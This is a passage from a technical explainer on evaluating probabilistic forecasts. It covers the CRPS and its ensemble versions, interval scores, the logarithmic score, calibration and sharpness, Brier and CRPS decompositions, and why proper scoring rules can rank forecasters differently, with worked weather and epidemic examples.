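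The two formulas agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the stretch of thresholds between them. A threshold x below the outcome lies between X and y with probability F(x), and between X and X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half the second probability from the first gives a net contribution of F(x) − F(x)(1 − F(x)) = F(x)². For a threshold above the outcome, the same calculation gives (1 − F(x))², and in both cases the result is the Brier score at that threshold.

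For the triangular temperature forecast and an outcome of 26°C, the average distance to the outcome is a little over 1.85°C and the credit is just under 1.17°C, so the CRPS is 0.69°C.

The CRPS also has a formula in terms of quantiles. A forecast's 90% quantile is the value that it gives the outcome a 90% chance of staying below, which for the triangular forecast is 27.8°C. The quantile loss at level τ charges τ for every degree by which the outcome is above the stated quantile, and 1 − τ for every degree by which it is below. At the 90% level, being too low costs nine times as much per degree as being too high, so a forecaster does best by naming a value that they expect the outcome to exceed only one time in ten. If q(τ) is the forecast's quantile at level τ and QL is the quantile loss, then

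CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ QL(q(τ), y) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1

The Brier formula divides the region between the cumulative curve and the step into vertical strips, one for each threshold, while the quantile formula divides it into horizontal strips, one for each probability level. The horizontal strip at height τ has length |q(τ) − y| and weight 2τ if the quantile is below the outcome, or 2(1 − τ) if it is above. Integrating 2τ from zero to F gives F², so the two formulas give the same total.

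### What the CRPS needs, and its units

If a forecaster names a single value, two draws from the forecast are always identical, so the credit for uncertainty is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. A single-value forecast of 25°C scores 1°C when the temperature reaches 26°C, which is worse than the triangular forecast's 0.69°C. Gneiting and Raftery see the CRPS as a direct way to compare probabilistic forecasts with single-valued ones.

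The CRPS does not need a density, which makes it convenient for rainfall. A good rainfall forecast puts some probability on exactly zero and spreads the rest over positive amounts, so its cumulative curve jumps at zero. The CRPS can be computed despite the jump. The logarithmic score can be used only if the scorer first decides how to compare a probability at zero with a density elsewhere.

The forecast needs a finite mean. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so heavy that the average distance between two draws is infinite, so the distance formula subtracts infinity from infinity. If outcomes followed such a distribution, every report would have an infinite expected penalty, and a forecaster would gain nothing by reporting honestly.

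Because the CRPS is a distance, it has the same unit as the outcome. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8 and doesn't change the ranking. Sharing the outcome's unit makes a single score easy to interpret, but it also means that the largest quantities can dominate a total.

### How fast the penalties grow

Both scores have simple formulas for a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If z = (y − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations between the outcome and the mean, they are

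Logarithmic score = ½ ln(2π) + ln σ + ½z²

CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For that forecast, the scores are:

| Outcome | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.919 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 1.419 | 0.602 |
| 4 | 8.919 | 3.436 |

The logarithmic penalty grows with the square of the outcome's distance from the centre of the forecast. Compared with an outcome at 0, an outcome at 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty and an outcome at 4 adds 8, so one outcome at 4 adds as much as sixteen at 1. With the CRPS, it adds as much as about nine. Far from the centre, the CRPS is almost exactly the distance minus 0.564, so it grows linearly. An outcome at 10 would score 50.9 on the logarithmic score and 9.4 on the CRPS.

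The harsher penalty may be fair, because under this forecast an outcome at least 4 standard deviations from the mean should occur only about once in 16,000 cases. Seeing one in a short track record is therefore strong evidence that the forecasts were too narrow.

The logarithmic penalty grows quadratically because of the shape of the normal curve. It grows only linearly if the forecast is a Laplace distribution, whose heavier tails fall off exponentially. A forecaster who worries about rare disasters can therefore reduce the penalty for extreme outcomes by reporting heavier tails, but under a proper score they should do so only if they believe the heavier tails are accurate. The CRPS eventually grows by one unit per unit of distance, whatever the shape of the forecast.

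The scores also reach their lowest values at different outcomes. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* that a forecast gets its best logarithmic score if the outcome falls at the peak of the density, and its best CRPS if the outcome falls at the median. Their example is a lopsided forecast for a positive quantity, with its peak at 1.5 and its median at about 2.5.

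### Scoring an ensemble

The simplest way to score an ensemble is to treat its M simulated values x₁, …, x_M, called members, as the whole forecast, each with probability 1/M, and put them into the distance formula:

plug-in CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose three ensemble members predict 22°C, 25°C and 27°C, and the temperature reaches 26°C. The distances to the outcome are 4, 1 and 1, which average 2. The distances between members are 3, 5 and 2. The double sum counts each of them twice, so it is 20, and dividing by 2 × 3² gives 1.11. The CRPS is therefore 2 − 1.11 = 0.89°C.

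With 10,000 simulated values, the double sum has 100 million terms. Jordan and colleagues' software avoids summing them all by sorting the values first, which gives exactly the same score with far less computation.

The logarithmic score is harder to compute, because a list of values has no density. The usual fix is to replace each value with a small smooth bump and add the bumps together. Jordan and colleagues warn that if the outcome falls in the tails of the ensemble, the score may depend heavily on the bumps' width, which the scorer has to choose. They recommend using the model's own formula for the density where there is one.

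### Small ensembles get worse scores

The plug-in CRPS penalises small ensembles even if their members are drawn from the true distribution. Its double sum over pairs of members includes each member's distance to itself, which is always zero. For an ensemble of M members, this multiplies the average distance between members by 1 − 1/M, so the score subtracts too little for the ensemble's spread.

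For an ideal ensemble, the size of the penalty is easy to work out. If the members are independent draws from the true distribution, the outcome is just one more draw. The average distance from a member to the outcome is then the same as the average distance between two members. Call it D. The expected score is

D − ½(1 − 1/M)D = ½D × (1 + 1/M)

An unlimited ensemble would score ½D. An ideal ensemble of ten members therefore scores 10% worse, and one of fifty members scores 2% worse.

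When ensembles differ in size, the continuous ranked probability score computed from their members can rank a biased model above a perfect one. Suppose the truth follows a standard normal distribution. A ten-member ensemble drawn from this distribution has an expected score of 0.621. A fifty-member ensemble with the right spread, but with every member shifted upwards by 0.4 standard deviations, has an expected score of 0.620, which is slightly better because lower scores are better.

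Roberts (2026) points out in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* that the plug-in score also rewards overconfidence. For normal forecasts whose members are independent draws, the distance formula shows that a ten-member ensemble gets its best expected score with a spread about 17% too small, and a fifty-member ensemble with a spread about 4% too small.

The correction is to leave out each member's distance to itself and average over the M(M − 1) pairs that remain:

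fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

For the three-member ensemble above, the credit rises from 1.11 to 1.67 and the score falls from 0.89°C to 0.33°C. A score is "fair" if its expected value is lowest when the members behave like draws from the true distribution. If the members are independent draws from one distribution, the expected fair score equals that distribution's CRPS, whatever the ensemble size.

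The independence condition matters because without it an ensemble can get a perfect score with no forecasting skill. Consider an ensemble with two members that always predicts −100°C and +100°C. Its average distance to any temperature in between is 100, and its credit is also 100, so its fair CRPS is zero every day. Its members are not independent draws, because someone placed them on opposite sides of every possible outcome.

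Nobody would submit that forecast, but training can push a model towards it. Roberts, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, studied methods that correct an ensemble by adjusting all its members together. Tuning these methods to minimise the fair CRPS made the ensembles too spread out, so part of the improvement in the score came from making the forecasts worse. A neural network that corrected each member separately avoided this problem. It kept or improved the reliability of weekly temperature forecasts whether it was trained on three members or nine, and whether it was applied to nine or a hundred.

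Forecasters disagree about which version to report. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS so that ensemble size does not affect the comparison. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which presents a global weather model, uses the plug-in version because the model's members do not meet the independence condition and because users receive the actual ensemble, not an infinite one. According to the paper, the two versions differ little at around fifty members. The Python package scoringrules also uses the plug-in version by default because, according to its guide *Ensemble forecasts*, people have to make decisions with the members they have.

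The plug-in score is suited to comparing the products that users receive, since a larger ensemble is a better product, and the fair score to comparing the models behind them. A ranking of models that mixes ensembles of ten and fifty members should use the fair score if the members are close to independent. A compromise is to adjust the mean score of one ensemble to the size of another. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) notes that this is possible under certain conditions, and that the fair score is the limit as the target size grows without bound.

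Logarithmic scores computed from ensembles are also biased by ensemble size. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction, using the meteorologists' name for the logarithmic score. In its examples, the corrected score ranked physical models above a climatological baseline at every ensemble size.

### Scoring quantiles

Epidemic forecasters often report only a few quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven central prediction intervals, with coverage levels from 10% to 98%. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile.

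A single interval has its own proper score. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

A wide interval costs more, and so does a miss. The weighted interval score combines K intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × interval scoreₖ] / (K + ½)

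Suppose a team predicts a median of 150 hospital admissions with an 80% interval from 100 to 200, but the actual number is 230. α is 0.2, so the interval score is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400, and its weight is 0.1. The absolute error of the median is 80, with a weight of one half. The weighted interval score is (40 + 40)/1.5, or about 53 admissions.

These weights make the score equal to twice the average quantile loss over the reported quantiles, so it is the quantile formula for the CRPS with a sum in place of the integral. The two scores almost agree when the intervals are numerous and evenly spaced. Bracher and colleagues compared them on 26 models from the 2016/17 FluSight challenge, using 23 quantiles, and found almost perfect agreement between the models' mean scores.

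The score also splits into a penalty for the width of the intervals and penalties for predicting too much or too little. In the FluSight data, the KCDE model averaged 0.25 percentage points and the SARIMA model 0.35. Their intervals were about equally wide, so SARIMA did worse because it had larger penalties for outcomes outside its intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater data, calls the weighted interval score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

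The logarithmic score has no comparable shortcut. A scorer could interpolate a density inside the intervals, but the forecast gives no information about how fast the tail falls off outside the 98% interval. Bracher and colleagues note that across about fifty US states, about one outcome a week will fall outside that interval even if the model is perfectly calibrated. These outcomes dominate a mean logarithmic score.

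### Should near misses earn credit?

A score is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecast assigned to what happened. For yes/no events, every score is local because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only smooth, proper local score.

Suppose a forecaster reports probabilities p₁, …, pₘ and receives the penalty s(pᵢ) if outcome i happens. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are q₁, …, qₘ wants to minimise the expected penalty, Σ qᵢ s(pᵢ). At the best report, moving a little probability from one outcome to another does not change the expected penalty to first order, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) must be the same for every i. If honesty is always best, then pᵢ = qᵢ, and q × s′(q) must be constant. A smooth, local, proper score must therefore be a multiple of ln q,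 plus a constant, which is the logarithmic score.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for locality, and his strongest argument is an example in which the CRPS favors a forecast that gave the actual outcome zero probability. The same thing can happen with temperature forecasts. Suppose forecaster A expects a high of either 7.5–12.5°C or 17.5–22.5°C, with equal chances and no probability in between. Forecaster B's forecast is the same but 5°C higher, at 12.5–17.5°C or 22.5–27.5°C. The temperature reaches 15°C. A has the better CRPS, 2.1°C against 2.7°C, because 15°C is A's median, even though B put half of the probability around that value and A put none there. The logarithmic score ranks B first, with 2.3 against infinity for A.

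The CRPS is still proper, but the problem can persist over many forecasts. Du points out that if the outcomes always fall near one value, tuning the centre of a two-humped forecast to minimise the CRPS will place the gap between the humps on that value.

Du's other arguments concern how to interpret the scores. A difference of ln 2 in mean logarithmic score, or one bit, means that one forecaster typically gave twice as much probability to what happened as the other did. Score differences also correspond to betting returns. If Carla had offered fair odds based on her rain forecasts, and Anna had split all her money between "rain" and "dry" each day according to her own probabilities, Anna would have turned $1 into $5.22 in five days, where 5.22 is the ratio of Anna's likelihood to Carla's.

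A change of variable also leaves differences in logarithmic score unchanged, but it can change CRPS rankings. Du gives an example with two wind forecasts. For wind speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one forecast has the better CRPS for wind speed and the other has the better CRPS for wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed, even though each forecast contains the same information in both cases.

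The case for crediting near misses starts from how forecasts are used. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, another guide to the scoringrules package, gives a simple example with three ordered categories, of which the third occurs. One forecaster was certain of the first category and another was certain of the second. Both get an infinite logarithmic score and a Brier score, summed over the categories, of 2. The CRPS for ordered categories, which sums the Brier scores of the cumulative probabilities, is 2 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second, who was only one category off.

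Bracher and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which two forecasters predict how many hospital beds a region will need. F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, while G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The region needs 190. F has the better logarithmic score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its wider distribution gives slightly more probability to exactly 190. G has the better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3. These interval scores come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which replaced slightly wrong values in the original paper. Planning for each forecast's pessimistic case, the 95% quantile, would have provided 118 beds under F and 128 under G. Both are far too few, but G would have left fewer patients without a bed.

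The logarithmic scores in this example come from probabilities of about 1 in 12,000 for F and 1 in 16,000 for G. Hardly any forecaster has enough data to tell such probabilities apart, and in practice they mostly depend on which family of curves the forecaster chose. This seems to be the best reason to doubt a ranking by logarithmic score where surprises are common, as in a new epidemic. Bracher and colleagues prefer the CRPS or the weighted interval score in such settings, though they accept that the logarithmic score may be more suitable if a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm.

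The CRPS is "sensitive to distance" only in a loose sense. It rewards a cumulative curve close to the step at the outcome, and for forecasts with a single hump this usually matches what people mean by a near miss. Gneiting and Raftery consider the sensitivity particularly desirable for forecasts with several humps, but in Du's two-humped example the CRPS rewards the forecaster who put no probability near the outcome. Du traces the claim of sensitivity to distance to a 1970 proof by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein for the version of the score with ordered categories. As Staël von Holstein noted, the proof relied on a restrictive definition of distance.

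The statistician Robert Winkler suggested that local scores suit problems of inference, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. If the question is which of two models better explains the data, only the likelihood matters, so probability placed near the outcome is irrelevant. If someone has to order beds, a forecast that is off by 60 is better than one that is off by 70. Du asks only that evaluations always include the logarithmic score, alongside any others, but nobody can compute it for forecasts that consist of 23 quantiles without making assumptions about the tails.

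## Calibration and sharpness

The logarithmic score and the CRPS treat near misses differently, but statisticians recommend both because each combines a forecaster's calibration and sharpness in one number. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. In a mean score, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other, so a miscalibrated forecaster can rank above a perfectly calibrated one. The common claim that proper scores reward forecasts that are both calibrated and sharp is therefore slightly misleading.

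### Checking calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they give a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability they use. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If a forecaster is overconfident, it rains on fewer than 90% of the days when they say 90%, and on more than 10% of the days when they say 10%.

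Grouping like forecasts rarely works for quantities, because a forecaster may never issue the same temperature distribution twice. The usual check looks at where each outcome landed within its own forecast. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the height of the forecast's cumulative curve at the outcome:

PIT = F(y)

The triangular temperature forecast from the first section gives a 68% chance of 26°C or colder, so if the temperature turns out to be 26°C, the PIT is 0.68. The PIT is below 0.1 exactly when the outcome is below the forecast's 10% quantile, which happens 10% of the time if outcomes follow the forecast distributions. The same argument works at every other level, so the PIT values then spread evenly between 0 and 1 and their histogram is flat.

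If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. It has a hump in the middle if they are too wide, and it slopes if they are biased. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) illustrates the first two shapes with normal forecasts that have the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. About 22% of outcomes fall outside the central 90% intervals when the standard deviation is a quarter too small, and about 4% when it is a quarter too large.

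For an ensemble, meteorologists plot the rank of the outcome among the members instead. With ten members there are eleven possible ranks, and each should come up equally often.

Gneiting and Ranjan prove that for yes/no events, a flat histogram (with a random adjustment for the jumps in the cumulative curve) is equivalent to matching frequencies. For quantities, a flat histogram is a much weaker condition that some poor forecasters satisfy.

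### Why calibration cannot rank forecasters

Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. *Calibeating* (2022) uses this example to question whether calibration is the right test of expertise.

A better-calibrated forecaster can be less useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each one will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. Someone else gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster is miscalibrated, because one of the five wins, a rate of 20%, but has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

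Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They measure the sharpness of forecasts for quantities by the width of the central prediction intervals. Gneiting and Katzfuß (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting*, add that forecasters should do this "on the basis of the available information set", since nobody can be both calibrated and sharper than their information allows.

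The principle of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration needs a strong form of calibration, as a case of a counterexample by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Suppose the true distribution is normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation alternates between 1 and 0.25. On days with the larger value, a forecaster issues an equal mix of two normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.5. On the other days, they issue the same shape at half the width. The histogram of probability integral transform values is exactly flat, so the forecaster passes the calibration check, even though the forecasts are sharper than the true distributions, with an average variance of 0.39 compared with 0.53.

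### The 2007 simulation

Gneiting and colleagues also ran a simulation to see how well the histogram check separates good forecasters from bad ones. Each day, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution to represent everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the atmosphere. It then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), the normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Pooled over many days, the outcomes follow N(0, 2).

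- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues N(0, 2) every day.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mix of N(μ, 1) and a copy of it that is one unit too high or one unit too low, depending on a coin toss.
- Hamill's forecaster picks one of three students at random. One student's forecast is the ideal one moved up by 0.5, another's is the ideal one moved down by 0.5, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69.

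The paper also discusses a sign-reversed forecaster, who reads μ with the wrong sign and issues N(−μ, 1), but does not simulate this forecaster. The sign-reversed forecaster's figures below come from formulas, and the other scores are averages over 10,000 simulated days.

| Forecaster | Flat histogram? | Width of 90% interval | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | yes | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
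| Hamill's | almost | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | yes | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | yes | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Sign-reversed | no | 3.29 | 3.42 | 1.39 |

All four simulated forecasters have histograms that look flat, so this check can't rank them. Both scores rank them in the same order, which is also the order of their interval widths, from narrowest to widest. But sharpness alone isn't a safe guide either, because the sign-reversed forecaster is as sharp as the ideal one. Its 90% intervals contain the outcome only 54% of the time, and it scores far worse than a forecaster who knows nothing about the day's weather.

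The unfocused forecaster is wrong every day, but its PIT histogram is exactly flat because two opposite errors cancel when the days are pooled. When the extra component is too high, outcomes tend to fall low in the forecast, and the average PIT is 0.37. When it is too low, the average is 0.63.

The scores of the ideal and climatological forecasters are easy to check. On the days when either one issues a given forecast, the outcome is just another draw from it. As with the unlimited ideal ensemble in the last section, the expected CRPS is therefore half the average distance between two draws. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, two draws are 2σ/√π apart on average, so

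expected CRPS = σ/√π

This is 0.564 when σ = 1 and 0.798 when σ = √2. The simulated value of 0.78 for the climatological forecaster is a little low, probably because the outcomes in that run fell closer to the centre than usual, with 51.3% of them inside the forecaster's central 50% intervals.

Forecasts are auto-calibrated if outcomes follow the stated distribution whenever the forecaster issues it. This is the strongest standard form of calibration for a single forecaster, but the ideal and climatological forecasters both satisfy it. The formula shows why sharpness is the right way to choose between them. If two auto-calibrated forecasters issue normal distributions, the one with the smaller average standard deviation has the better expected CRPS.

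*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) sets a stricter test, which requires a forecaster's PIT histogram to be flat whatever the other forecasters predict. The climatological forecaster fails this test against the ideal forecaster, because when the ideal forecaster predicts high values, most outcomes fall in the upper half of the climatological forecast. The unfocused forecaster also has problems in the tails, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024).

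### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Suppose a forecaster uses the probabilities p₁, …, p_K. They say pₖ on a share wₖ of the days, and it rains on a fraction qₖ of those days. Within that group, the mean Brier score is

(pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ)

This is the calculation that proved the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. The overall frequency of rain, r, is the weighted average of the qₖ, and this gives

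Σ wₖqₖ(1 − qₖ) = r(1 − r) − Σ wₖ(qₖ − r)²

Averaging the group scores and substituting gives the decomposition that Murphy published in 1973:

mean Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − r)² + r(1 − r)

The first sum is miscalibration, the average squared gap between the probabilities the forecaster gave and how often it rained when they gave them. The second is discrimination, which is large if the frequency of rain differs widely between the forecaster's groups. It has a minus sign because lower scores are better and discrimination improves the score. The last term, uncertainty, is the score of someone who always reports the overall frequency, and it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

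In the earlier five-day example, it rained on two days out of five, so the uncertainty is 0.24. Carla always said 30%. Her miscalibration is 0.01 and her discrimination is zero, which gives her a score of 0.25. Ben said 100% on one day, when it rained, and 0% on the other four, one of which was rainy. His miscalibration is 0.05, five times Carla's, but his discrimination is 0.09, so he scores 0.20 and ranks above her.

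### What a mean score trades

More data would not necessarily remove this effect. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a forecaster says 90% and 10% equally often. The event follows 80% of the time when they say 90%, and 20% of the time when they say 10%. They are overconfident by ten percentage points in both directions, so their long-run Brier score is

0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17

A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. The overconfident forecaster rightly ranks first because their forecasts contain useful information about which events will happen.

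Now keep the same forecasts, and therefore the same sharpness, but vary how often the event follows them.

| Event follows "90%" / "10%" | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% / 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |

At 70% and 30%, the forecaster only ties with the constant 50%, and below that they do worse. Discrimination measures the information that forecasts carry about the outcomes. Without that information, sharper forecasts are miscalibrated and don't improve the score.

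Under a proper score, a forecaster can make up for poor calibration with enough discrimination, so the score does not enforce "sharpness subject to calibration". One consequence, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, is that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better on both calibration and discrimination.

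This trade-off also arises when people average forecasts. Suppose rain depends on two independent clues, each of which is favourable half the time. The chance of rain is 90% if both are favourable, 50% if one is, and 10% if neither is. One forecaster sees only the first clue and another sees only the second. Each says 70% when their clue is favourable and 30% when it isn't, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.21. The average of their forecasts is miscalibrated, because when both say 70% it rains 90% of the time. But it scores 0.19, better than either of them, because its discrimination is 0.08, compared with 0.04 for each forecaster, and its miscalibration is only 0.02. For forecasts of quantities, Gneiting and Ranjan prove that an average of different forecasts that each pass the histogram check is always too spread out.

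Some users may want to put more weight on calibration than a proper score does. An overconfident forecaster can cost them money if, for example, a 90% forecast triggers an expensive precaution that would not be worthwhile at 80%. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, studied 6,761 expert forecasts and found that the CRPS penalized poor calibration less than the Classical Model did. The Classical Model scores experts partly by a statistical test of their calibration.

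But miscalibration is often easier to repair than a lack of sharpness. A user who knows the pattern can read "90%" as 80% and "10%" as 20%, which improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16. No relabelling helps a forecaster who always says 50%. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons* (2025) applies this idea to weather models that output a single value. It converts the outputs of AI models and physics-based models into distributions by the same statistical method, then compares their mean CRPS. This ranks the models by how much information their outputs contain, which can differ from a ranking of the forecasts as issued.

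### Why the parts are hard to estimate

Anna, the third rain forecaster, used a different probability on each of the five days, so each group contains a single day and its observed frequency of rain can only be 0 or 1. The formula then produces two meaningless figures, attributing her entire score of 0.108 to miscalibration and giving her the maximum possible discrimination, 0.24.

The usual solution is to group similar forecasts into bins. Anna's four lowest forecasts average 25%, and it rained on one of those four days. Counting all four as 25% lowers her miscalibration to 0.008 and her discrimination to 0.09. But the parts now add up to 0.158, the score of the rounded forecasts rather than the ones she made.

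Even with sensible bins, chance makes calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts, divided among the ten values 5%, 15%, …, 95%. The observed frequencies will differ from these values by chance, and the estimated miscalibration will average about 0.017. That is more than the 0.01 for the overconfident forecaster above, who really was miscalibrated.

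Merkle and Hartman describe another difficulty, which affects tournaments with questions on many topics. The overall frequency of "yes" depends on how the organisers happened to word the questions. Take the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, and reverse the wording of every question that got 10%. All the forecasts are now 90%, and the event happens 80% of the time. The score is still 0.17, but the parts have changed:

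0.01 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.17

Discrimination has disappeared, even though the forecaster's knowledge has not changed. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the parts over the possible ways of coding the answers.

### Splitting the CRPS

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, set out a general recipe based on three mean scores. S is the score of the forecasts as issued, S_c is the score of recalibrated versions of them, and S_r is the score of a constant forecast made from all the observed outcomes. Then

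miscalibration = S − S_c

discrimination = S_r − S_c

uncertainty = S_r

For the forecaster who says 90% and 10%, the three scores are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25, which give the same parts as before. Recalibrating whole distributions is the difficult step with the CRPS. Grouping identical forecasts fails for the same reason as it did with Anna: if every distribution is different, each recalibrated forecast is a spike at the outcome, so S_c is zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration.

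Arnold and colleagues use isotonic distributional regression instead. One forecast is "higher" than another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as great a chance of exceeding that threshold. Among the sets of distributions that keep this order, the method finds the one with the lowest mean CRPS. If Tuesday's forecast was higher than Monday's, for example, its recalibrated version must be at least as high as Monday's recalibrated version. The original forecasts and the constant forecast both keep the order, so the recalibrated forecasts score at least as well as either. Miscalibration and discrimination therefore cannot be negative.

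The method requires no choice of bins, but it works only if enough pairs of forecasts can be ordered. Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations can't be ordered, because their cumulative distribution functions cross. Arnold and colleagues address this by ignoring the parts of the forecasts that lie well outside the range of observed outcomes, where most of these crossings occur. The method doesn't work for the logarithmic score, because the recalibrated distributions have no densities.

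Other methods recalibrate the forecasts separately at each threshold or quantile, and an older one by Hersbach uses the ranks of ensemble members. Arnold and colleagues applied these methods to one-day-ahead ensemble forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. The forecasts had a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm and an uncertainty of 1.21 mm.

| Recalibration method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
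| --- | --- | --- |
| Grouping identical forecasts | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Isotonic distributional regression | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Separately at each quantile | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Separately at each threshold | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach's method | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Even without the useless first row, the estimates of miscalibration differ by a factor of four, partly because the methods test for different kinds of calibration. A forecast can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one. Hersbach's method can also give a negative value for discrimination.

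None of this affects a ranking by mean CRPS, because every row adds up to 0.75. The parts help explain a ranking, as long as the same method produced them for every forecaster. In Arnold and colleagues' study of rainfall in four European cities, the raw ensembles discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated, and statistical correction improved their CRPS considerably. Methods that assumed a fixed distribution shape did better on discrimination, while more flexible ones did better on calibration. Scores got worse as the lead time increased from one day to five, because the forecasts lost discrimination.

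## Why proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently

In a mean score, better discrimination can make up for poor calibration, but how much it does so depends on the proper rule. Two proper rules can therefore rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, even on the same questions. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution scores best in expectation, and it does not fix the order of the other forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently "even for infinite amounts of data".

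### A reversal with ten outcomes

Forecaster A always issues N(0, 1), the standard normal distribution. Forecaster B always issues N(0, 9), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. Of the ten outcomes, nine are 0 and one is 6.

| | A: N(0, 1) | B: N(0, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CRPS when the outcome is 0 | 0.234 | 0.701 |
| CRPS when the outcome is 6 | 5.436 | 4.358 |
| **Mean CRPS** | **0.754** | **1.067** |
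| Logarithmic score when the outcome is 0 | 0.919 | 2.018 |
| Logarithmic score when the outcome is 6 | 18.919 | 4.018 |
| **Mean logarithmic score** | **2.719** | **2.218** |

A ranks first on the CRPS and B ranks first on the logarithmic score. Under both rules, A does slightly better on each 0 and much worse on the 6. Under the CRPS, A's loss on the 6 equals its gain from 2.3 zeros, so the nine zeros more than offset it. Under the logarithmic score, offsetting the loss would take 13.6 zeros.

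If 10% of outcomes were 6 in the long run, both pairs of mean scores would stay the same, and the two rules would continue to rank the forecasters differently. A has the better CRPS if fewer than about 30% of outcomes are 6, but the better logarithmic score only if fewer than 7% are. Neither forecaster is close to the true probabilities. A forecaster who gave 0 a probability of 90% and 6 a probability of 10% would have a mean CRPS of 0.54.

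### Every proper rule is a mixture of decisions

Suppose a yes/no event has a true probability of 5%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 10%. The first has the better expected Brier score, with a divergence of 0.0016 against 0.0025, but the second has the better expected logarithmic score, with 0.017 against 0.041.

Now consider someone who can buy protection against the event, at a price of θ for every $1 of damage it would prevent. They should buy it if the probability of the event is above θ. Compared with a person who knew the outcome in advance, someone who follows this rule with a forecast p loses

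- θ if they buy protection and the event does not happen
- 1 − θ if they don't buy it and the event happens
- nothing otherwise.

This loss, L_θ(p, y), is itself a proper score, though not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on whether p is above θ. Apart from technicalities, every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted mixture of these losses:

S(p, y) = ∫ w(θ) L_θ(p, y) dθ, for θ from 0 to 1

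where the weights w(θ) are never negative. A rule can also put a lump of weight on a single threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Schervish in 1989.

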